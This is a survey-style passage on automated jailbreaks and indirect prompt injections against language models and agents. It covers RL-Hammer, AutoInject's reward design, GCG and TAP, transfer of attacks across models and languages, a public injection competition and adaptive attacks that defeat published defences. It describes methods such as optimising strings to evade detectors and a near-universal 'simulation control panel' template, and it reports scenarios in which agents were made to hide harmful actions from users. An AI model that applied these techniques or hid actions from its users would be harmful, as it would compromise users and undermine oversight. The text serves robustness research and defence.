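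| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |

The paper's text claims at least 80% on every target, but the rates in the last two rows are lower. Those rates are still very high for models on which the handwritten injections never worked.

RL-Hammer succeeded less often on AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools. Its success rate was 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Resistance to the attack explains only part of the drop, because the agents carried out the attacker's instruction only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively, even when the researchers presented it as the user's own. RL-Hammer's success rates were high relative to those limits.

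RL-Hammer's main weakness is that it repeats one attack that works. It often settles on a few fixed sentences before and after the goal, which someone could reuse without the trained model. Wen and colleagues added a reward for variety, but the attacker model learned to earn it with superficial changes. It varied capital letters and phrasing when the measure compared wording, and put an unrelated question in front of the same injection when the measure compared meaning. Separate training runs did find different strategies. If a tester fixes only the weakness found by one such attacker, that is little evidence that the model resists other attacks.

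Training also takes about 99,000 queries, from 310 training goals, eight attempts at each and 40 passes through the data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice this and ban the account.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, need at most 260 queries for each pair of user task and attacker's goal. Their attacker, called AutoInject, is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes a suffix to a plain injected instruction. They dealt with the shortage of successes by adding a comparison to the reward:

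reward = α × (attack succeeded) + β × (user's task succeeded) + γ × P(new suffix beats the best so far)

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the new suffix with the best earlier one and estimates which is more likely to work. Two suffixes that both fail may still get different scores, such as 0.7 and 0.3, and that difference is enough to learn from. The weight γ changes during training so that the comparison guides the early search without outweighing real successes later.

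The middle term makes the attack less conspicuous, since a user whose task succeeds has less reason to look for trouble. GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80.4% without an attack. A real attacker could rarely see whether a stranger's task had succeeded, so this term suits someone practising on their own copy of the product or a company testing its own agent. The attack can also run without it.

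Across all of AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts, because AutoInject could try up to 260 suffixes per case, while the templates were fixed texts.

Results are more informative when the methods have the same query budget. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases and evolutionary search in 13.9%. AutoInject with both its training and its comparisons removed succeeded in 17.4%. On the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, this reduced version succeeded in 90.5% of cases, and the full method only raised this to 97.7%. Almost any sensible proposals work against an easy target, and training helps more when successes are rare.

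Defenders have also begun to use trained attackers. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a separate RL-Hammer attacker against each model it tests, and *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attackers trained by self-play. *PISmith* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer did less well when the injection was in a long document, so it is not the strongest test in every setting.

### Access, queries and readability

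The methods ask for different things from an attacker and leave different traces.

| Method | Access to the target | Typical effort | Text it produces | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | 256,000 evaluations per suffix | Mostly gibberish | New random starts give new strings |
| PAIR and TAP | Black-box | Tens of queries per request for PAIR | Ordinary language | TAP explores several lines at once |
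| Genetic search | Black-box | Population size × generations | Sometimes unreadable | Depends on the population |
| RL-Hammer | Black-box | About 99,000 queries in training, then one per attack | Ordinary language | Low within one attacker |
| AutoInject | Black-box | Up to 260 queries per case | Varies | One odd pattern recurs across many cases |

The effort these attacks require is not quite comparable. GCG needs the model's weights, but its evaluations run on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else can count or block them. Queries to a commercial model cost money and leave a record. A universal prompt or a trained attacker model can be reused, so even 99,000 queries may be cheap for someone with many victims.

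Readability matters mainly because gibberish is easy to filter. Wen and colleagues tested the attacks against a filter that flags improbable text, and it caught 85% of GCG's prompts and none of RL-Hammer's. They had not rewarded RL-Hammer's attacker model for fluency, but it started as an ordinary language model and kept producing fluent text.

### Results on larger and newer models

Hofer and colleagues made the most direct comparison of GCG and TAP on agents. They used 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each consisting of a user task and an attacker's goal, and used GCG to choose 15 tokens before the injected instruction and 15 after it. Chen and colleagues later followed the same protocol, which allows a rough ranking on Qwen3-4B.

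| Method | ASR on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.2% |
| GCG | 23.0% |
| Random changes, guided by AutoInject's reward | 30.0% |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini as the attacker | 36.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% |
| TAP with GPT-5 as the attacker | 44.6% |

Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject beats TAP, but their TAP figure matches the result for TAP with the weaker attacking model. TAP does slightly better than AutoInject when GPT-5 is the attacker. The top three are too close to rank on 80 cases. The choice of attacking model mattered more, especially in the search for universal injections, where replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 raised TAP's success rate from 10.7% to 45.2%.

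GCG's poor performance is more surprising, since it has the most information about its target. Hofer and colleagues tested how much the gradients contributed by replacing them with random proposals and keeping the rest of the method the same. On two of the four workplaces, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. So the gradients added nothing in this setting, and any success GCG had came from testing many candidates and keeping the best.

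One explanation is that a one-token estimate is too crude when the loss varies sharply from token to token. Chen and colleagues favour another explanation, that GCG optimises for the wrong outcome. Its loss rewards the model for starting to agree, but an injection succeeds only if the model then calls the right tool with the right details. Agreement is much closer to the real goal in a jailbreak, which may be why GCG works better there.

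GPT-5 was far harder to attack. TAP's success rate fell to between 4.5% and 4.7% per attempt, and suffixes that GCG had found on small models worked less than 1% of the time. Repeated attempts can still raise the overall chance of success. The researchers ran four separate searches for a universal injection and tried each result six times, and at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the task pairs.

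Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that claimed authority and ordered it to drop the user's task, while GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders or asked the user for more details. GPT-5 was more likely to follow an injection that looked like a normal part of the document, such as payment details on a bill, or that presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task. A detector that looks for commanding language would probably miss these injections.

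Hofer and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient attack, only on two models with 4 billion parameters. They tested larger and newer models with suffixes found on a small one, so the low success rates show that those suffixes did not transfer to GPT-5. They don't show that GCG would fail if someone ran it directly on a large model. Kurakin and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarize the study as showing that optimization-based methods, by which they mean gradient attacks such as GCG, are "not as effective" on larger and more recent models. The distinction makes no practical difference for a closed model like GPT-5, because outsiders cannot run GCG on it. It does matter for large open-weight models, on which the study did not run GCG directly.

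Some automatic attacks still work on newer models, since RL-Hammer succeeded in 72% of attempts against GPT-5. The gap between that rate and TAP's 5% has at least two causes, which nobody has measured separately. The tests differ in difficulty, because InjecAgent, used for RL-Hammer, gives the agent two tools, while AgentDojo, used for TAP, gives it many. RL-Hammer also had tens of thousands of practice attempts, while TAP's search tree allowed about a hundred candidates. A fair comparison would run both attackers on the same cases with the same number of attempts.

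*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, finds that newer and larger models are not consistently more robust. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of undefended runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. A small model may sometimes avoid compromise because it fails to carry out the attacker's task, as Hofer and colleagues suspect of Gemma3-4B.

The attacker's capability has a more consistent effect. In the TAP experiments, a stronger attacking model did better against both targets and in both kinds of search. Kurakin and colleagues, who used a team of agents as the attacker, likewise found that every model they tested became easier to mislead as the attacker became more capable. A measurement of a model's resistance therefore goes out of date, because the same method will get stronger whenever someone uses a better attacking model.

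## Transfer across requests, tasks, languages and models

A search that takes a lot of computation is worthwhile if the attacker can reuse its result. A search that needs a model's weights threatens a closed model only if the result also works on that model. Researchers have measured both kinds of reuse since 2023, and their results at first seemed to conflict.

### Universality and transfer

An attack text is universal if it works with many different requests or scenarios. It transfers if it works on a request, task, language or model that the attacker did not make it for. For example, the suffix that Zou and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on nearly all the requests used in the search and transferred to most new ones. Neither result shows whether it would work on another model.

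Suppose an attacker uses one forbidden request to make four texts on model A, then tries each text on 100 new requests and on model B. The results in this table are invented.

| Text | Model A, original request | Model A, 100 new requests | Model B, original request | Model B, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Works | 90 work | Fails | 0 work |
| Q | Works | 2 work | Works | 1 works |
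| R | Works | 88 work | Works | 85 work |
| S | Works | 1 works | Fails | 0 work |

An attack text can be universal, transferable between models, both or neither. A string of tokens that exploits a quirk in one model's weights might be universal on that model but not transfer to another. A story written around the details of one request might transfer to another model without being universal.

Transfer rates, like success rates, depend on what the researchers count. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, define transfer as success on both models:

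p transfers from A to B ⟺ p succeeds on A and p succeeds on B

Their transfer rate is the number of attacks that work on both A and B divided by the number tried. Other researchers divide by only the number that work on A. If 40 of 100 attacks work on A and 20 of those also work on B, the transfer rate is 20% by the first method and 50% by the second. A low rate by the first method may only mean that few of the attacks worked on A.

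### From open models to ChatGPT

In 2023 Zou and colleagues used GCG, their token-swapping search, to find suffixes that worked against two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They ran the search twice with 25 forbidden requests. A third run added two more open models, Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they could not see, using 388 requests not used in the search.

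| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
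| At least one of these four texts works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row allows four attempts per request, so it is not comparable with the others. The PaLM 2 figures are also generous, because the researchers drew eight responses from that model and counted a success if any of them complied. (The paper's introduction gives up to 84% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the detailed results do not support that for GPT-4.)

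Longer or better-optimized suffixes did not always transfer better. Joining the three suffixes raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 but lowered it against GPT-4, which often responded with a request for clarification. Success on unseen models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the suffix did not get worse on the source models. The search had probably begun to overfit to those models.

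Zou and colleagues suspected that the results overstated how vulnerable GPT models were compared with Claude. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its copy. An input filter may also have blocked some attempts on Claude. The researchers warned the companies before publishing and expected these particular suffixes to stop working.

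### The same search on 13 open models

The 2023 results led many people to believe that such suffixes transfer reliably. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They ran GCG three times for each source model or group of models, for up to 24 hours per run. A classifier called Llama Guard judged whether the answers were harmful, and the researchers subtracted the harmful answers a model gave anyway:

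gain = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it

Suffixes from repeat searches on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat. But the average gain in attack success was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had gone through preference training for safety. Models trained only on example answers were generally easier to attack, with exceptions such as OpenChat-3.5.

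Suffixes made on preference-trained models did not transfer reliably either. Those made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. However, the search hardly succeeded on the larger model itself. The average gain there was 4 points, and two of the three suffixes never worked on any of the requests in the search. The results for the larger model's suffixes therefore show more about how well that model resists GCG than about transfer.

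Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the 2023 experiment, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Their results on Llama-2-7B-Chat varied widely from run to run, which suggests that finding an excellent suffix can be partly luck. They don't claim to refute the earlier experiment, which showed that some suffixes transfer, but their 2024 study showed that an attacker cannot count on finding one.

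Transfer to new requests was much more dependable. The researchers tested suffixes made with 25 requests on 25 similar ones and on four other sets, which covered subjects such as hate speech and tax fraud. On four models that had learned safety from example answers, the gain was higher on the 25 similar requests than on the originals. It was also substantial on three of the other sets, but smaller on the fourth, which contains at least one harmless question. All the requests were about equally short, so the suffixes might work less well on longer ones.

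One comparison suggests that the method of safety training affects how well a model resists attacks. Meade and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. With no attack added, this copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of harmful requests, averaged over five test sets, and the chat model gave none. Yet GCG broke the copy within a few steps, while the chat model mostly resisted it. Meta had probably also given the chat model far more safety training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of its preference training.

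### Shared safety gaps or shared representations

An attack that works on one model may work on another because their safety training has similar gaps. This explanation follows from mismatched generalization, the idea that jailbreaks exploit forms of text that safety training didn't cover. Developers who use similar safety examples would leave similar gaps. Another possible explanation is that models trained on similar text learn similar internal representations, so the same input affects them in the same way even if their safety training differed.

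The two explanations differ on whether transfer should depend on how similarly two models process harmless text, such as recipes and homework questions. If gaps in safety training are responsible, it should not. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 requests, which made 10,329 attack prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. The StrongREJECT grader scored the responses from 0 to 1. An attack's strength on a model was its average score, and it counted as successful if its best score was at least 0.5.

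To compare two models, the researchers fed both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal values about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest values:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either

If two models agree on 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43.

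The researchers examined all 380 pairs of source and target models. An attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of them were successive versions of Llama 70B. Models from one family usually share safety training as well as representations, so the correlation can't show which of the two explains the transfer.

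Angell and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence because it changed the similarity between models. For three pairs of models from different families, they tuned the source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the source's own refusals, to preserve its ability to refuse, but none of the target's responses to harmful requests. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source became more likely to work on the target. New suffixes made on the tuned source also transferred better than those made on the original.

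An attacker could therefore build a practice model for a closed product using only its answers to harmless questions. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' representations, not merely a failure of safety training to generalize. The evidence suggests that representations play a role, but harmless answers might also carry traces of the target's safety training, such as a cautious tone.

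Similarity cannot fully explain transfer. Meade and colleagues made a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training the same base model on the original's answers, so attacks developed on the copy should have transferred well to the original. Yet none of their source models, including the copy, produced more than negligible transfer to the original. They did not measure similarity, but the most likely explanation is that the original's safety training blocked attacks that the copy could not.

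### Attacks on the text and attacks on internal values

Text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models that accept images, but two studies in 2024 could not get image jailbreaks to transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that transfer depends on whether an attack changes the input that all models share, such as the text (a data-space attack), or the internal values that one particular model computes from its input (a representation-space attack).

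Their proof uses a simple network that turns an input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and combines them with a list of weights, w:

output = w · φ(x)

Two networks that give the same output for every input can still respond differently when an attacker changes their internal values. For example, one network might store two numbers, a and b, in that order and output the first, while another stores them in the opposite order and outputs the second. Both always output a, so any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second's stays the same.

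Large models have thousands of internal numbers. If one network's representation is a random rotation of another's, an attack on the internal values is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect, relative to the effect on the first network, is roughly:

√(2 ÷ (π × number of internal dimensions))

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

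Experiments on language models showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues searched for jailbreaks made of numbers fed directly into a model in place of tokens. These often worked on the model they were designed for but almost never on other, independently developed models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model. The researchers had tuned these versions by different amounts on different data, but the versions' internal values remained closely aligned. Image jailbreaks behave like these attacks, probably because each model has its own component for converting images into values the language model can use. Text suffixes, by contrast, transferred between some of these image-reading models, and a single suffix's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across unseen models.

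The theory covers only networks that differ by a simple transformation, and the attacks on internal values gave unstable results even on their own targets. The proof still bears on the two explanations of transfer, because a text attack can transfer as long as two models respond alike to the same text, even if their internal values differ.

This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' findings, because their measure compares which prompts lie close together in each model's representations, and rotating the internal values doesn't change that. Two of Gupta's rotated networks would count as identical by that measure. So "similar representations" may mean little more than that two models group texts the same way. Shared grouping seems to help a strong attack transfer, but the target's safety training can still stop it.

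Attacks can also transfer from large models to much smaller ones. Cai and colleagues made jailbreaks for three models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and tried them on six models with between 125 million and about a billion parameters. The transfer rate varied greatly with the models and the attack method. The small models often gave at least a few unsafe answers to the jailbreaks but almost never gave any to harmless questions, so Cai and colleagues use unsafe answers from small models as a warning that a prompt may be a jailbreak. But they did not compare the jailbreaks with the same harmful requests sent plainly. A small model with little safety training might answer those anyway, in which case the attack has not really transferred.

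### Transfer between languages

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested two jailbreak methods on six models in ten languages. One method rewrites a request in formal logic notation, which they did in English before translating the words inside the formulas. The other, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, combines rules against refusing with an optimized string. Atil et al. used a version optimized for GPT-4o. The table gives the share of 200 HarmBench requests that received an unsafe answer, with one response per request, for three models and six languages.

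| Model and method | English | German | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 4.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, formal logic | 61.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, optimized prompt | 15.0% | 30.5% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain request | 6.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
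| Claude Sonnet 4, optimized prompt | 0.0% | 30.5% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, plain request | 2.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, optimized prompt | 99.5% | 99.0% | 94.5% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 71.0% |

With plain requests, the open models were usually safest in English and least safe in languages with little training text, such as Telugu. Jailbreaks tended to reverse this pattern, and across the six models Telugu was the safest language under both methods. Atil and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak works only if the model can understand it. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not answer questions in Base64 because it could not read them.

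The closed models fit this pattern less well. The optimized prompt worked much better on GPT-4o in Bengali than in English. On Claude Sonnet 4, it failed on every English request but succeeded on nearly half of the Swahili ones, so testing only in English would have missed that the attack can work on Claude. In English, the prompt also worked far better on Qwen than on GPT-4o, the model it was optimized for, so an attack that does poorly on its source model may still work well on others.

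The language comparison has some weaknesses. The rates leave out answers that the judge called invalid, so a model may look safe in Telugu partly because it wrote nonsense. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested. Native speakers checked a sample of its verdicts in nine languages, but nobody had yet checked the Swahili ones.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest body of evidence on transfer between recent models comes from human attackers in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it in collaboration with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them succeeded.

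The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or a shopping service, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The injection has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

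An attack usually succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that its final reply hid this from the user. Seven scenarios used only the program and two only the language model. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly what action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. But they had only one place to put text and could not follow up after the agent responded. The organizers also turned off separate safety filters and, for most models, extended reasoning.

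Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

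More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Robustness depended more on the model family, and so probably on how its maker trained it.

To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pair of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on all 13 models in the competition and on two others.

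| Model on which the attacks had worked | Attacks selected | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 109–182 each | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in instruction-following to beat strong safety training. The same pattern would also appear if attacks simply differed in strength, since only strong ones can beat a robust model.

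Of the selected attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5%, or about 67 attacks, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus figure overstates transfer because the selected attacks include 44 that people had originally made on Opus itself. At least half of those worked again, so they make up about a third or more of the successes on Opus. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

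The organizers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Other researchers can study these at little risk to commercial products. The organizers shared the full set only with British and American government institutes.

The competition also produced attacks that were close to universal. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly the same wording, and the largest group had 63 attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the model would treat the injected text as privileged instructions. A single participant wrote them all, with small changes from one to the next, so they are versions of a reusable template rather than a single universal text. The count of 21 includes every scenario where the template worked at least once, on any model,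 and leaves out failed attempts, so it is not a success rate.

Broad tactics were less reusable than this template. Only one tactic was among the three most effective in more than one of the settings of tool use, coding and computer use. An attacker who wants an agent to run a command probably needs a different pretext from one who wants it to click a button.

### Uneven effort and copied attacks

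In a competition, people choose which model to attack, how long to keep trying and what to reuse. About 50 participants accounted for 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on the skills and habits of a small group. One participant who was very good at attacking coding agents could noticeably change the rates for coding.

The organizers hid the models' names, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants. Models with higher success rates did not systematically attract more people, so differences in the number of attackers probably don't explain the ranking. But the attackers' skill or persistence may still have differed between models.

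Success rates per attempt also depend on how people work. Someone who tries 500 new ideas and finds one that works has a rate of 0.2%. If they then make 100 small variations on it and half of them work, the combined rate rises to 8.5%, though the model is no weaker. The organizers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one word changed counted as new. An attempt also counted as a failure unless the participant submitted the result for judging, and participants differed in how often they did so.

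Copying between models affects the transfer results more directly. A participant may develop an injection on a weak model and then find that it also works on a robust one. If the organizers select it as an attack on the robust model, its success on the weak model will look like transfer from robust to weak, although the participant developed it on the weak one. A participant who refines an injection on several models at once is in effect making one attack for all of them. These practices may partly explain why attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked so widely. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that copying may have inflated transfer.

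Running each attack only once has the opposite effect, since many attacks work only some of the time, even on the model they first succeeded against. An injection that works one time in ten on each of the nine closed models in the competition would still fail on all nine 39% of the time if tried once on each. Some of the 95 Qwen attacks may therefore work on a closed model if someone tries them often enough.

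## Testing robustness against fixed and adaptive attackers

If a new model resists all 95 attacks that the Arena's organizers published, the tester has learned that those 95 texts don't work on it. Robustness is a stronger property. In computer security, a system is robust if the strongest attacker in a stated threat model cannot reliably make it fail. The threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what they can see and change, how much they know about the defence, and how much time and computation they have. Without one, "robust" has no definite meaning, since a model may withstand a stranger who can send it only one email but fail against someone who has its weights.

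A fixed test uses a list of attacks that somebody wrote beforehand. In any scenario:

success of the best attack on the list ≤ success of the best attack the threat model permits

A high attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed list of attacks proves that a system is weak, but a low rate may only mean that the list lacks an attack that works. Low rates also become less informative over time, because developers test and train on the same public lists, while a real attacker chooses a text after the developer has finished.

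Earlier research on image classifiers produced many defences against slightly altered images that make a classifier err, and other researchers regularly broke those defences with variants of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of language-model defences had fallen below the standard that image-classifier research had met a decade earlier. Most papers reused stored attacks or ran a general-purpose search without adjusting it to the defence.

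### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. These defences add protective wording to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, put a detector in front of the model, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

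Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, all following the same loop as the searches described earlier. Each proposed candidate texts, scored them, selected the most promising and updated the process that generated the next ones. An attack becomes adaptive when the score comes from the complete defended system, so a text that succeeds against the model but triggers the detector scores badly.

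| Attacker | How it proposes texts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Swaps tokens, using GCG | The model's loss |
| Reinforcement learning | A model writes a text and revises it over five rounds, in 32 separate sessions per case | A score designed for each defence, which also updates the attacker's weights |
| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries | The target's output and a rating from 1 to 10 by another model |
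| People | More than 500 participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes | The agent's visible reasoning and tool calls |

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They consider gradient methods unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly tested each one as its original paper had, and those tests differ. They checked the successes by hand, since a high score could be misleading. In one experiment, the trained attacker earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the target echo it but showed nothing about the defence.

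The headline rates also depend on which model the defence protects. The researchers ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with seven of the defences and several models. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence. The 90% figure therefore does not hold for this model, although some of the defences hardly helped it.

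The fixed test would have revealed none of this. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether a defence helped. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios, while the search succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with people on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. That comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. These results are good evidence that a large crowd succeeds in more scenarios than one automated run, but weak evidence that a skilled person beats the search.

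### White-box attacks on eight defences

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against an attacker with white-box access to the agent and the defence. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, the benchmark with two tools per case, and two small agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their attacks added an optimized string to a plain injected instruction.

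Their treatment of detectors shows what adapting means in practice. The search minimizes two losses together:

joint loss = α × attack loss + (1 − α) × detection loss

The attack loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, and the detection loss falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. α sets the balance between the two losses. One detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but after optimization it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

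Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases for every defence on both agents. The Llama agent had followed only 9% of the plain injections when it had no defence, so adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against the defended agent than plain injections had against the undefended one. This is probably because an optimized string is a stronger attack than a plain instruction, not because the defences weakened the agent. The main results don't include optimized attacks on undefended agents, so they don't show how much protection each defence adds.

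More recent tests show smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences for the small model Qwen3-4B. The highest ASR, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks had ASRs of up to 50% against adaptive ones.

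### From broken defences to a general conclusion

These results support an argument against relying on fixed tests:

1. A defence is robust only if the strongest attacker in its threat model usually fails.
2. The evidence for most of these defences came from attacks that nobody had designed to beat them.
3. Attackers who did adjust their methods to the defence usually succeeded.
4. Real attackers can make such adjustments too.
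5. A low success rate on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand a real attacker.

The opening premise is a definition of robustness, and a developer may reasonably want to meet a weaker standard. Many attackers copy attack texts from the internet, so a defence that stops only those still prevents some harm. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call useful but limited.

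The third premise rests on a selection of well-known defences. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Their results therefore aren't evidence against such designs and don't show that every possible defence will fail. The argument depends only on low scores on fixed tests being common among defences that later fail, and such scores were common in this selection.

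People dispute the fourth premise most. Few criminals have a copy of the defence, a cluster of processors and a team of specialists, so the tests may measure robustness against a kind of attacker who is very rare in practice.

Some evidence goes against this objection. Participants in the competition did not know whether a defence was in place, yet they broke every scenario. Against one hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time with it. The search also needed little computation. Successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The necessary skill is also becoming easier to obtain. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes tests where AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read a defence's source code, worked out its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks to match. These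 attacks raised success rates against three recent defences by up to 50–60%.

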